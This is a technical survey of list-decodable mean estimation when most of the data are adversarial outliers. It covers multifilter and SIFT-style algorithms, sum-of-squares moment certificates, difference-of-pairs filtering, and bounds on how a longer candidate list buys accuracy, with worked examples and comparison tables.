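Each round takes about nd operations per version of the data. Most of them go to finding the direction of largest variance, which the algorithm does by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the covariance matrix, without writing the matrix out. Every round removes at least one point from each version, so there are at most n rounds, with at most 4/α² versions in each. The total time is of order n²d/α², up to logarithmic factors.

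### Two clusters and some scattered outliers

Suppose 1,000 points lie on a line, with σ = 1 and α = 0.48. The 480 inliers follow a bell curve around 0, and the adversary places 480 points in an identical cluster around 100. It also spreads 20 points evenly between −1,000 and −500, and another 20 between 600 and 1,100. The overall mean is about 50, far from both clusters.

The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the variance threshold, so we set the threshold to 100 here. The algorithm then accepts a dataset once its total variance falls below 200.

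The total variance starts at about 29,000. Cutting an α/8 fraction of the points, or 60 points, from each end leaves an interval from about −1.4 to 101.4. Doubling the interval's length around the same center extends it to −53 and 153, so it contains both clusters but none of the scattered points. The variance inside it is about 2,500, well above 100, so reducing the weight of the far points would not be enough and the algorithm has to split the data.

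A cut at c = 50 with margin R = 40 is acceptable. The upper version keeps the points above 10, which are the false cluster and the 20 high outliers. The lower version keeps the points below 90, which are the inliers and the 20 low outliers. Each version drops half the data, while the rule for R = 40 requires dropping only about 6%. The squares add up to 500² + 500² = 500,000, half the limit set by the potential function.

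In the lower version, the 20 low outliers pull the mean to about −30 and raise the variance to about 22,400. Cutting 6% from each end leaves an interval from about −2.0 to 1.5, and the variance around it is close to 1. Because this interval is short, the algorithm reduces the weight of far points instead of splitting again. The outlier at −1,000 loses all its weight. The one at −500 is about half as far from the interval, so it loses about a quarter of its weight. In this first round, the 20 outliers together lose the equivalent of about 12 points, while the 480 inliers together lose less than a ten-thousandth of one point.

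After seven such rounds, the total variance is about 160, and the algorithm accepts the mean of the remaining weight, about −0.3. Some of this weight is still on outliers, but too little to matter. The same steps applied to the upper version produce a candidate near 100.3, so the final list is −0.3 and 100.3.

In many dimensions, the steps are the same, but the algorithm chooses a new direction for each version of the data in every round. It might split one version along one direction, remove outliers along a second and then split again along a third.

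### Reducing the running time

The factor n² in the multifilter's running time comes from samples in which each round removes only one outlier. An adversary can put outliers on different axes, each much farther out than the next, so that the direction of largest variance points almost exactly at the farthest one. After removing it, the algorithm has to find a new direction for the next. Three other methods reduce the number of rounds.

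Cherapanamjeri and colleagues start with a guess ν for the mean and assign it a cost. They choose weights for the data, with no point counting for more than 1/(αn), to minimise the total spread around ν in the 1/α directions where it is largest. If a single cost could measure the squared distance from ν to the true mean, the algorithm would only have to reduce it. No function of the data can do this when several means are plausible. But Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for any guess far from the true mean, at least one of two useful things happens:

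- The cost is between 0.4 and 1.1 times the squared distance to the true mean. The algorithm can then project the data onto the directions of largest spread, try a few randomly chosen points as new guesses, and keep the one with the lowest cost.
- The weights that minimise the cost identify a group of points made up overwhelmingly of outliers, which the algorithm can remove safely.

When a round fails to reduce the objective by at least half, the algorithm records a candidate mean, removes the weight associated with it and starts again. The error is of the optimal order, σ/√α, and the running time is proportional to nd times a power of 1/α.

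*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* presents SIFT, a method that filters the data without splitting it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most, and SIFT uses about 1/α of them at once. It rescales these directions to have equal variance, which stops one extreme cluster from dominating, and then reduces the weight of points far from the mean. As the total weight falls, the inliers' share of it rises. When three quarters of the weight has gone, the inliers still have at least half of theirs, so their share has at least doubled.

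SIFT stops when only about 1/α directions can still have large variance. The certificate shows that the weighted mean is accurate in all other directions, so the algorithm tries randomly chosen data points only in these 1/α directions. This works because a typical inlier, measured in only 1/α dimensions, lies about σ√(1/α) from the true mean, which is the best possible order of error. With α = 0.01 and d = 10,000, a typical inlier may be 100σ from the mean in the full space but only about 10σ away in the 100 remaining directions.

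The basic version of SIFT still needs up to n rounds. A faster version, FastSIFT, scores points using a changing combination of many directions, so one round can catch outliers in all of them. The number of rounds then grows only with a power of log n and log d. FastSIFT runs in about nd/α time, which is about how long it takes to find the 1/α main directions once. That step had also been the bottleneck for separating ordinary clusters.

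In *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) remove this remaining factor of 1/α. As an example of where the factor matters, they give image collections with hundreds or thousands of classes, for which α can be around 0.001. Their algorithm, FastMultifilter, returns to splitting and filtering the data along single directions, but chooses the directions to avoid the long sequences of one-point removals. For any fixed ε₀ > 0, it runs in time of order n^(1+ε₀)d.

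The table omits constant factors throughout and logarithmic factors in the running times. The last column applies the formulas to a million points in 1,000 dimensions with α = 0.01. All the methods return a number of candidates proportional to 1/α, though the multifilter does so after pruning.

| Method | Order of error (at α = 0.01) | List length | Running time | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
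| Convex program, Charikar and colleagues | σ√(log(1/α)/α) (21σ) | 1/α | polynomial | not stated |
| Multifilter, *Iterative Multi-Filtering* | σ log(1/α)/√α (46σ) | 1/α | n²d/α² | 10¹⁹ |
| Descent on a cost, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | σ/√α (10σ) | 1/α | nd/α^C, with C at least 6 | 10²¹ or more |
| SIFT, *Nearly-PCA Time* | σ/√α (10σ) | 1/α | n²d/α | 10¹⁷ |
| FastSIFT, same paper | σ/√α (10σ) | 1/α | nd/α + 1/α⁶ | 10¹² |
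| FastSIFT with simpler final step | σ√(log(1/α)/α) (21σ) | 1/α | nd/α | 10¹¹ |
| FastMultifilter, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2021) | σ log(1/α)/√α (46σ) | 1/α | n^(1+ε₀)d | 4 × 10⁹ for ε₀ = 0.1 |

The cost-based method looks slow in this example because α is small. With α = 0.3 and the same million points, its formula gives about 10¹² steps, compared with 10¹⁶ for the multifilter. The exponent of 6 is an estimate from the SIFT paper, which suggests that a tighter analysis would reduce it to about 4. FastMultifilter has the best running time for small α, but its error guarantee is worse than those of FastSIFT and the cost-based method by a factor of log(1/α).

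These are all worst-case bounds, and none of the five papers has a section on experiments. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* calls its method "practically viable" because each round is simple and because the number of rounds is expected to be far below n on reasonable datasets. That expectation comes from experiments with similar filters on data where outliers were a minority. It is plausible, since the worst case requires a very particular arrangement of outliers, but it remains a prediction for data with a corrupted majority.

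The constants hidden in the error bounds are a bigger concern for anyone who wants to use these methods. In the proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, a candidate counts as close if it is within 2,000σ/√α of the true mean, which is about 6,300σ at α = 0.1. Proofs of this kind rarely try to keep constants small, so the actual error is probably much lower, but the theorem doesn't establish how much lower. Anyone implementing the multifilter would also have to choose the variance threshold by trial and error, because the multifilter's proof requires only that the constant be "sufficiently large".

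## Higher moments and sum-of-squares proofs: smaller errors at higher cost

The algorithms in the last section use only means and variances, and their error stays at about σ/√α even when the inliers are exactly Gaussian. An algorithm must use higher moments to get closer to σ√log(1/α), the best possible order of error for Gaussians.

### What the variance misses

Suppose that α = 0.01 and that the inliers come from N(μ, I), where μ lies 7 units from the origin in some direction v. The adversary draws the outliers from a Gaussian with mean −0.07 and variance 0.5 along v, and from a standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. The inliers contribute 0.01 × (7² + 1) = 0.5 to the average squared position along v, and the outliers contribute the other 0.5. The full distribution has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, so it has the same mean and covariance as N(0, I).

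Anyone who knew v could plot the points along it and see the clump at 7. But in 10,000 dimensions, means and variances alone give an algorithm no basis for choosing v over any other direction. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart point out that this is why the convex program of Charikar and colleagues does no better on Gaussian inliers than on any others with bounded covariance.

The fourth moment reveals the hidden cluster. It is 3 for N(0, 1) but about 27.7 along v, and the 1% of points near 7 account for 27 of that. If the adversary only has to match the Gaussian's variance, the cluster can be as far as 9.9 from the origin. Keeping the fourth moment at 3 would limit that distance to 3.8, and keeping the sixth at its Gaussian value of 15 would limit it to 2.7.

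The variance certificate from the last section extends to higher moments. Suppose that in every direction the deviations from a set's mean ν, raised to an even power t, average at most M, and that a fraction α of the set are inliers. With t-th powers in place of squares, the same steps show that the distance D between ν and the inliers' mean satisfies

D ≤ (M/α)^(1/t).

If a set's moments are no larger than those of N(0, I), the bound at α = 0.01 is 10 using the variance, 4.2 using the fourth moment and 3.1 using the tenth. Beyond the tenth moment it slowly rises, because the Gaussian moments M grow quickly with t. At α = 0.0001, the bound falls from 100 using the variance to about 4.4 at t = 20. The best t is about 2 log(1/α).

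To use this certificate, a learner has to check the t-th moment in every direction. The direction with the largest variance is quick to find with an eigenvector calculation, but finding the direction with the largest fourth moment means maximising a polynomial of degree four, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general. Kothari and Steinhardt (2017), in *Better Agnostic Clustering via Relaxed Tensor Norms*, note that even approximating the maximum within some fixed factor cannot be done efficiently if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. The algorithms below avoid the problem by assuming either that the inliers are Gaussian or that their moment bounds have a proof a computer can find.

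### The polynomial multifilter

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart assume that the inliers come from N(μ, I). Their multifilter looks for a polynomial of degree t whose average or variance on the data is much larger than it would be for a Gaussian centred at the sample mean. A polynomial is a weighted sum of products such as x₁x₂ or x₃², so treating each product as a coordinate makes the search an eigenvector calculation again. Higher degrees require more computation because there are more coordinates. In 1,000 dimensions, there are about 500,000 products of degree up to 2 and about 170 million of degree up to 3.

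In the example above, a suitable polynomial is p(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, where x is the position along v. Under N(0, 1) it has mean 0 and variance 1. On the corrupted sample its variance is about 13.4, and its values average about 35 on the inliers and −0.35 on the outliers. The multifilter can split the data between these two groups, just as it would split two clusters on a line.

The position of an inlier along a given line has variance 1 wherever μ is, so any excess must come from outliers. But the variance of p on the inliers depends on μ. It is 1 + 2m², where m is the position of μ along v, so it is 1 if μ is at the origin and 99 if μ is 7 away. A large variance of p may therefore mean that there are outliers to remove, or only that the sample mean is a poor guess for μ. An algorithm that always removed points when this variance was large could throw away the inliers.

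Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart solve this by testing whether the polynomial's variance on the inliers could be large. That variance is an average of squares of other polynomials evaluated at μ. The algorithm can write these polynomials down but can't evaluate them, because μ is unknown. Instead, it rewrites each square as a function of several points that is linear in each point separately. In one dimension, for instance, μ² is the average of the product xy over pairs of independent inliers x and y. The algorithm then substitutes sample points one at a time. If the size of the result jumps at some step for some choices of point, the algorithm has found a linear function that varies too much, and it can use that function to split or clean the data. If no jump occurs, the polynomial's variance on the inliers is small enough that the polynomial is safe to use.

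When no degree-t polynomial has too large a variance, the sample mean is within about α^(−1/(2t)) of μ, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent contains 2t because the variance of a degree-t polynomial depends on moments up to degree 2t. At α = 0.0001, ignoring constants, the error is 100 with linear functions, 10 with quadratics and 4.6 with cubics. The list still has length of order 1/α. The number of samples grows as d^O(t), meaning d to the power of some constant times t, and the running time is (dt/α)^O(t).

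For any fixed ε > 0, a degree of order 1/ε therefore gives error α^(−ε) in polynomial time. The abstract gives the error as α^ε, which must be a typo, because an error that shrinks as inliers become rarer would contradict the paper's lower bound of order √log(1/α). With t of order log(1/α), the error is close to log^(3/2)(1/α) and the running time is (d/α)^O(log(1/α)), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. At α = 0.01, this error formula gives 9.9, hardly an improvement on 1/√α = 10. The advantage appears only when inliers are rarer. At α = 0.0001, the formula gives 28, while 1/√α is 100.

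The authors suggest that the method may be practical for small t. Its main limitation is that it relies on knowing the Gaussian's higher moments exactly, so it doesn't extend to inliers that merely have thin tails.

### Sum-of-squares proofs

The inequality a² + b² ≥ 2ab holds for all real numbers because

a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)²,

and a square is never negative. A sum-of-squares proof always has this form. It shows that one polynomial is at least as large as another by writing the difference as a sum of squares of polynomials. The degree of the proof is the highest degree that appears in it.

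Some moment bounds have proofs like this. Suppose each coordinate of a data point is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. For a direction v = (v₁, …, v_d), let ⟨v, x⟩ be the sum of the products vᵢxᵢ, which is the position of x along v when v has length 1. Multiplying out the fourth power and averaging gives

3‖v‖⁴ − average of ⟨v, x⟩⁴ = 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴).

Each vᵢ⁴ is the square of vᵢ², so this one line proves that the fourth moment is at most 3 in every direction.

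A computer can search for such proofs because every sum of squares corresponds to a matrix without negative eigenvalues, and finding such a matrix with the right entries is a convex problem. For moments of degree t, Kothari and Steinhardt give a running time of (nd)^O(t). The search can fail even if the inequality is true, because some nonnegative polynomials aren't sums of squares.

Inliers with mean μ have certifiably bounded moments of degree t, with bound M, if the polynomial

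M‖v‖^t − average of ⟨v, x − μ⟩^t

is a sum of squares of polynomials in v. For N(μ, I) the t-th moment is the same in every direction, so with the right M the difference is exactly zero and there is nothing to prove.

A failed search is also useful, because it produces a pseudo-expectation. This is a linear rule that assigns a number to every polynomial in v of degree up to t, assigns 1 to the constant 1, and never assigns a negative number to a square. An average over actual directions has the same properties, but a pseudo-expectation need not come from any set of directions. Applied to ⟨v, x⟩^t, it gives each data point x a score. If the search fails to find a proof that the data's t-th moments are below some limit, the average score over the data exceeds that limit. But the average score over the inliers can't exceed M, because a pseudo-expectation satisfies every inequality that has a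 sum-of-squares proof of degree t. High scores therefore belong mostly to outliers, and an algorithm can filter by score as it would by distance along a direction.

### Estimating the mean from certified moments

Kothari and Steinhardt turned this into a list-decoding algorithm that requires certified moment bounds but does not require a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm follows the convex program of Charikar and colleagues but uses t-th moments instead of variances. Later papers usually cite the 2018 conference version for this result, which has David Steurer as a third author.

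As in that program, every data point xᵢ gets its own location wᵢ, with a limit on how closely the locations can follow the data. The program chooses the locations to keep the t-th moments of the differences xᵢ − wᵢ small under every pseudo-expectation. Kothari and Steinhardt impose the limit by requiring the sum of ⟨zᵢ, wᵢ⟩^t to be small for every collection of vectors zᵢ with small t-th moments. When t = 2, this is equivalent to the limit on the ellipsoid in the earlier program.

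If the program finds such locations, those of the inliers are close to μ on average, for the following reasons.

1. The differences wᵢ − xᵢ have small moments because the program made them small, and the differences xᵢ − μ have small moments because the inliers do. Adding them shows that wᵢ − μ has small moments as well.
2. The vectors wᵢ − μ are therefore among the collections zᵢ covered by the limit, so ⟨wᵢ − μ, wᵢ⟩ is small for most inliers. Since μ is a fixed vector, ⟨wᵢ − μ, μ⟩ is also small for most of them.
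3. Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves exactly ‖wᵢ − μ‖², which must be small too.

If the program fails, it returns pseudo-expectations that give each point a score, the lowest cost any location could achieve for that point. The inliers' average score is at most a quarter of the whole sample's. The algorithm then downweights points by score and tries again, as in the earlier program. By the time it succeeds, the inliers have lost at most a third of their weight.

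As with the earlier program, the first set of locations is only roughly right. If two clusters are close together and a third is far away, the first run may separate only the distant one. The algorithm therefore runs again on each group of nearby locations. It forms these groups using the fact that every large subset of a set with bounded moments has nearly the same mean as the whole set.

If the inliers' certified t-th moments are of order σ^t, the final list has at most 4/α candidates, and one of them is within a constant times σ/α^(2/t) of μ. The exponent 2/t is twice the 1/t that is possible with unlimited computation. Fourth moments therefore give an error of order σ/√α, which a variance bound already gives, so the improvement starts with sixth moments. Ignoring constants, the error at α = 0.0001 is 100σ for t = 4, 22σ for t = 6 and 10σ for t = 8.

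### Which distributions qualify

For several years, researchers knew of certificates only for distributions with a special structure, such as Gaussians and thin-tailed distributions that have independent coordinates or the same shape in every direction. Kothari and Steinhardt then found certificates for a much larger class, the Poincaré distributions. In these, the variance of any smooth function f(x) is at most σ² times the average squared slope of f.

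This condition rules out distributions with two separate clumps. A function that is 0 on one clump and 1 on the other, and rises only in the empty space between them, has positive variance but zero slope wherever there are data. Every Gaussian with bounded covariance satisfies the condition, even if its coordinates are correlated, and so does every distribution whose log-density curves downwards at least as fast as a Gaussian's.

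The proof for fourth moments uses the fact that, in any direction, the fourth moment equals the variance of the squared deviation plus the square of the ordinary variance. The Poincaré condition bounds the variance of every quadratic function of the data, including the squared deviation. Bounds on variances are bounds on the eigenvalues of a matrix, which always have sum-of-squares proofs. Kothari and Steinhardt repeat the idea for higher moments, subtracting lower-order terms at each stage.

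They left open whether the same holds for all subgaussian distributions, those whose tails along every line are at least as thin as a Gaussian's. Many of these are not Poincaré. For example, suppose half of the points come from a Gaussian with variance 0.5 in every direction and half from one with variance 1.5, both centred at the origin. In 10,000 dimensions, a point's squared distance from the origin is about 5,000 in the first half and 15,000 in the second, so the variance of the squared distance is about 25 million. The Poincaré condition then holds only if σ is at least 25, although the data has variance 1 in every direction. Other arguments cover this mixture, but not every subgaussian distribution.

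Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, proved that every subgaussian distribution has certifiably bounded moments of every even degree, with bounds of the same order as a Gaussian's. This surprised people in the field, who had tended, with good reason, to expect counterexamples. Under the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture that certain graph problems are hard, some distributions have Gaussian-like moments up to any chosen degree but no useful certificate even for the fourth moment. The theorem doesn't conflict with this, because a subgaussian distribution has Gaussian-like moment bounds at every degree.

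The proof uses a theorem of Michel Talagrand, which implies that the expected maximum of a collection of linear functions is at most a constant factor larger for subgaussian data than for Gaussian data. The t-th moment isn't linear in the data, but Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) rewrite its largest pseudo-expectation as the maximum of expressions that are linear. The Gaussian certificate then gives the bound. Their argument shows that the required squares exist without constructing them, which is enough because the algorithm searches for them itself.

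List-decodable mean estimation can therefore achieve an error of α^(−O(1/t)) for any subgaussian inliers. The best earlier polynomial-time guarantee for all subgaussian distributions was of order 1/√α, the same as for bounded covariance. Users also no longer have to check a technical condition that is difficult to verify on real data, although thin tails remain a substantial assumption.

### Filtering differences between points

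Both the polynomial multifilter and the program of Kothari and Steinhardt are complicated by the fact that μ is unknown. *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) removes μ at the start by working with the differences x − y between pairs of data points. The difference between two inliers has mean zero whatever μ is, and its t-th moments are at most about 2^t times as large as those of a single inlier. The fraction of all differences that are between two inliers is about α², or 1% when α = 0.1.

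The algorithm searches for a sum-of-squares proof that the differences have bounded t-th moments. If the search fails, it produces a score for each difference. The algorithm then discards each difference with probability proportional to its score and searches again. On average, at most α²/6 of the discarded differences are between inliers, which is one in 600 at α = 0.1. With probability at least 2/3, half of the differences between inliers remain when the search succeeds.

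The algorithm must now get from pairs back to points. It links two points if their difference has survived. If all the inliers were linked to each other, any large fully linked group containing them would have a mean close to theirs. Half of their links may be missing, so the algorithm also links points that have many neighbours in common. This is safe because x − z is the sum of x − y and y − z, so if both are usually small, x − z is too. The algorithm then picks a random data point, collects its neighbours, removes those with too few links to the rest, and outputs the mean of the remaining points.

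If the random point is an inlier with enough links to other inliers, the output is close to μ. The proof shows that, after a successful filter, this happens with probability at least α/24, so repeating the random choice a number of times proportional to 1/α produces the list. The constant is large. If the probability is only α/24, then at α = 0.1 a 90% chance of including a good candidate requires about 550 repetitions.

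The simplicity also reduces accuracy. The two rounds of linking through common neighbours and the final comparison of means each worsen the error bound by some power of α, and the proven error is of order √t · α^(−6/t) for Gaussian inliers. Matching the 1/√α error of the variance methods already requires moments of degree 12. When t is a large enough multiple of log(1/α), however, α^(−6/t) becomes a constant and the error is of order √log(1/α), the best possible for a list of this length. At α = 0.01, reducing that constant to about e takes t ≈ 28, and the theorem requires a power of two, so t = 32. In 1,000 dimensions d^t is then 10⁹⁶, so nobody could run the algorithm at that setting, though the result does settle what is achievable in quasi-polynomial time.

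The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues (2022) is still clearly faster than Kothari and Steinhardt's at the same t. It runs in time polynomial in n·d^t, so the exponent of d grows only in proportion to t. Kothari and Steinhardt's runs in time (nd)^O(t), and because n must grow as d raised to a power proportional to t, the exponent of d is of order t².

Their main application is to sparse means, where at most s of the d coordinates of μ are nonzero. Controlling the moments in directions with at most s nonzero coordinates is then enough. The algorithm adds a switch zᵢ for each coordinate. The equation zᵢ² = zᵢ forces the switch to be 0 or 1, and vᵢzᵢ = vᵢ forces vᵢ to be zero when the switch is 0. The switches must add up to s. At the end, the algorithm keeps the s largest coordinates of the candidate mean and sets the others to zero. This at most triples the error measured in sparse directions.

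The benefit is that the number of samples grows as a power of s·log d instead of d. With s = 10 and d = 10,000, s·log d is about 92. The running time still contains d^t, because the program must handle all d coordinates. Without limits on computation, about s·log(d)/α³ samples would be enough for any t, but there is evidence that efficient algorithms can't come close to this.

In the table, t is the degree of the moments, so the polynomial multifilter appears with polynomials of degree t/2. The table uses σ = 1 and omits logarithmic factors and constants that depend on t, except where t depends on α. Every method returns a list whose size is of order 1/α.

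| Method | Assumption about the inliers | Order of error | Samples | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance methods of the last section | bounded covariance | α^(−1/2) | d/α | polynomial in n, d and 1/α |
| Polynomial multifilter, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart | N(μ, I) | α^(−1/t) | d^O(t)/poly(α) | (d/α)^O(t) |
| The same, t of order log(1/α) | N(μ, I) | log^(3/2)(1/α) | (d/α)^O(log(1/α)) | (d/α)^O(log(1/α)) |
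| Convex program, Kothari and Steinhardt | Poincaré, or other certified t-th moments | α^(−2/t) | d^(t/2)/α for Poincaré | (nd)^O(t) |
| The same with the certificates of Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) | any subgaussian | α^(−O(1/t)) | poly(d^t, 1/α) | (nd)^poly(t) |
| Difference of pairs, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2022) | certified t-th moments and light tails | α^(−6/t) | d^O(t)/α | poly(n·d^t) |
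| The same, t of order log(1/α) | N(μ, I) | √log(1/α) | d^O(log(1/α)) | poly(n·d^t) |
| The same for sparse means | certified t-th moments in sparse directions and light tails | α^(−6/t) | (s log d)^O(t)/α | poly(n·d^t) |

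## Trading a longer list for a more accurate candidate

With enough moments, the algorithms in the last section reach an error of order √log(1/α) for Gaussian inliers. No algorithm that returns a list of length polynomial in 1/α can do better. This leaves open whether the limit comes from the corrupted data or from the short list. A learner allowed to return a billion candidates instead of ten can include guesses, and some of them might be much closer to the true mean.

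### Guessing which points are genuine

The simplest approach is to pick small groups of points at random and list each group's average. If genuine points come from N(μ, I), the average of m of them lies about √(d/m) from μ, so a group of d/ε² genuine points gives error of about ε. Each point is genuine with probability α, so the learner needs about (1/α)^(d/ε²) groups before one is likely to be entirely genuine. With α = 0.1, d = 100 and ε = 0.5, each group has 400 points and the list has about 10⁴⁰⁰ entries.

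*First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise* (Diakonikolas, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this baseline. If the inliers' average squared distance from their mean is at most S², a list of about (1/α)^(S²/ε²) candidates is enough. For N(μ, I), S² equals d, which is why the list is impractically long in high dimensions. But if S = 1, with the same α and ε, 10,000 groups of four points are enough, whatever the dimension.

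A learner with Gaussian data could also take the short list from the counting argument and surround each candidate with a fine net of points. In the example with d = 100, that takes at most about 10¹⁸¹ points. This is far fewer than 10⁴⁰⁰, but still too many to be useful, because the length again grows exponentially with d. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody knew before their work whether a list whose length doesn't depend on d could reach a small error.

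They prove that one can. For inliers from N(μ, I), with α at most one half and any ε up to 10√log(1/α), there is a list of at most

L = exp(C · log²(1/α)/ε²)

candidates with one of them within ε of μ, where C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. They also prove that some samples require a list of this form, with a smaller constant in place of C. When ε is about √log(1/α), the formula gives a power of 1/α, in agreement with the earlier results. For Gaussian inliers, then, the error floor comes from insisting on a short list. With C = 1, the list for α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 has about 1.6 billion entries in any number of dimensions. Halving ε multiplies the exponent by four.

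### Why the older proofs stop at √log(1/α)

Most earlier proofs rely on finding a group of αn points with well-behaved moments that shares at least α²n points with the inliers. Such a group contains at least an α fraction of the inliers, and the proofs use this overlap to show that the group's mean is close to the inliers' mean.

The argument can't show that the means are very close. When α = 0.1, for example, the tenth of the inliers farthest out in some direction has thin tails and overlaps with the inliers as much as the argument requires, but its mean is 1.75 away from μ. At α = 0.01, the distance is 2.67. Chen and colleagues explain that this kind of argument gives no way to distinguish the inlier distribution from the same distribution conditioned on an event of probability α.

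### Counting means that are close together

The new proof goes back to the regions of the counting argument. Suppose L means are all α-consistent and every two are at least ε apart. Let qᵢ be the fraction of N(μᵢ, I) that falls in Rᵢ, the region closest to μᵢ. As before, each region holds at least αqᵢ of the sample, so

q₁ + q₂ + … + q_L ≤ 1/α.

In the earlier argument, the means were so far apart that every qᵢ was close to 1. When the means are only 0.5 apart, a typical qᵢ may be one in a million, and the proof has to show that the sum still exceeds 1/α once L is large enough.

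A symmetric example shows where the formula for L comes from. Each mean lies on its own axis, ε/√2 from the origin, so every two means are exactly ε apart. A point belongs to Rᵢ if its i-th coordinate is the largest of its coordinates on these L axes. A draw from N(0, I) lands in each Rᵢ with probability 1/L. A draw from N(μᵢ, I) has its i-th coordinate raised by ε/√2. The largest of L standard Gaussian values is typically around √(2 log L), far out in the tail, so this small increase multiplies the probability of landing in Rᵢ by about e^(ε√log L). Summed over all L means, the probabilities that a draw from N(μᵢ, I) lands in Rᵢ total about e^(ε√log L), which exceeds 1/α when L exceeds exp(log²(1/α)/ε²).

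For an arbitrary arrangement of means, let Wᵢ be the set of points whose inner product with μᵢ is larger than with any other mean, and let pᵢ be the probability that a draw from N(0, I) lands in Wᵢ. The pᵢ add up to 1, and in the symmetric example each is 1/L. If we shift Rᵢ so that μᵢ moves to the origin, the shifted region contains Wᵢ and a border of width ε/2 around it.

By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all sets with a given probability under N(0, I), a border adds the least probability to a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary). With ε = 0.5, a half-space of probability 0.1 grows by a factor of 1.5, one of probability 10⁻⁶ by a factor of 3.3, and one of probability 10⁻¹² by a factor of 5.8. In general, qᵢ is at least about pᵢ · e^(cε√log(1/pᵢ)) for some constant c, so the sum of the qᵢ is large if many of the means have a small chance of winning.

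The argument would fail if a few means won almost every draw. If the pᵢ were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum of the qᵢ would stay bounded however many means there were. Sudakov's inequality rules this out. It implies that when the means are at least ε apart, the expected value of the largest ⟨x, μᵢ⟩ is at least a constant times ε√log L, so it grows without limit with L. But with these winning chances and all the means within a distance r of the origin, this expected value could never exceed about 2.4r. The wins must therefore be spread over many means. Chen and colleagues quantify this with Hölder's inequality, in the most technical part of the proof.

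Since the bound depends on r as well as ε, they first use the short list to divide the problem into balls of radius 10√log(1/α). They then halve the radius repeatedly, counting how many smaller balls are needed to cover the means in each larger one, so that the ratio of radius to separation is always 2. The finest scale contributes most of the total, which gives an exponent of order log²(1/α)/ε², or about 21 at α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. Applying the argument only once inside each ball would give an exponent of order log⁴(1/α)/ε⁶, or about 1,800 for the same values.

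### Samples that force a long list

The lower bound reuses the Gaussian construction from the section on short lists, in which half of the sample comes from N(0, I) and the adversary adds a small tail along each axis to make another mean consistent. The number of tails the adversary can add depends on the distance r of these means from the origin. The density of N(μᵢ, I), scaled by α, is below the density of the half already there except beyond about log(1/(2α))/r along the axis, so the adversary only has to add the tail past that point. As r shrinks, the point moves outwards and the tail's mass, which is below exp(−log²(1/(2α))/(2r²)), shrinks too, so the adversary can add more tails.

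If r is slightly more than √2 · ε, the means are more than 2ε apart and no candidate can be within ε of two of them. At α = 0.1, there is room for more than 800 such means when ε = 0.5, about 12 million when ε = 0.25, and about 7 × 10³¹ when ε = 0.1. (The printed proof places the means at 2ε and has a slip in its constants. The final exponent should contain 1/32 where it has 1/8, which doesn't affect the form of the bound.)

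### Finding the candidates

An algorithm can't search all of a high-dimensional space, so it can't build its list the way the existence proof does. Chen and colleagues begin with the rough candidates from the difference-of-pairs algorithm in the last section, one of which is within order √log(1/α) of μ. They treat each candidate in turn as the origin and look for a low-dimensional subspace that nearly contains μ.

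The search for the subspace uses the Hermite polynomials x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on. The polynomial h_t of degree t averages mᵗ under N(m, 1), so at every degree the average is zero when m = 0 and nonzero otherwise. In d dimensions, the degree-t Hermite tensor of a point is a table of dᵗ numbers, and its average over N(μ, I) is the table of all t-fold products of the coordinates of μ.

The algorithm averages these tables over the data for every degree up to 2t, where t = 100 log²(1/α)/ε². If an average table is too large, outliers must be the cause, because the inliers' average is moderate. The algorithm scores each point by how well its table lines up with the average, and removes one point at random with probability proportional to its score. In any round, the chance of removing an inlier is at most e^(−100t), so almost all inliers remain.

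When the filter stops, every average table has a limited total size. If we arrange such a table as a matrix with d rows, it can have only a few large singular values, so only a few directions contribute much to it. The subspace is the span of these directions over all the degrees. Its dimension is t^O(t), which is very large but doesn't depend on d.

The true mean μ must lie within ε of this subspace. In any direction perpendicular to it, the average of h_t² over the remaining data is at most twice its value under N(0, 1). If μ extended more than ε in such a direction, the average over the inliers would be at least 3/α times the Gaussian value. Since the inliers make up an α share of the data, the overall average would then be at least three times the Gaussian value, which contradicts the bound. A shift of ε multiplies the average of h_t² by e^(ε√t), up to a constant in the exponent, so t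 must be of order log²(1/α)/ε² to produce a factor of 3/α.

The algorithm tries every point of a fine grid in the subspace. It accepts a point ν if it can give the data weights between 0 and 1 that sum to αn, so that the moments of the weighted data around ν nearly match those of N(0, I). Finding the weights is a convex problem. The algorithm then keeps a subset of the accepted points that are at least a fixed fraction of ε apart.

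The proof must still show that the final list is short, since matching moments is a weaker requirement than consistency. The regions Rᵢ have flat sides, and a distribution that matches enough Gaussian moments puts almost the same mass as a Gaussian in any region with a limited number of flat sides. The counting proof therefore also applies to the accepted points, and the list has the same length as before, up to the constant C. Chen and colleagues prove this without turning the counting proof into a sum-of-squares proof, which they say doesn't seem easy to do.

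### What the accuracy costs

The running time is

d^(C log²(1/α)/ε²) + exp(exp(Õ(log²(1/α)/ε²))),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The informal version of the theorem in the paper's introduction prints a single exponential in the second term, but the full theorem and its proof give a double one. The double exponential comes from the last step. A region can have almost as many sides as there are candidates, so the number of moments to match is itself exponential in log²(1/α)/ε², and the search takes time exponential in that number. The required sample size is doubly exponential too.

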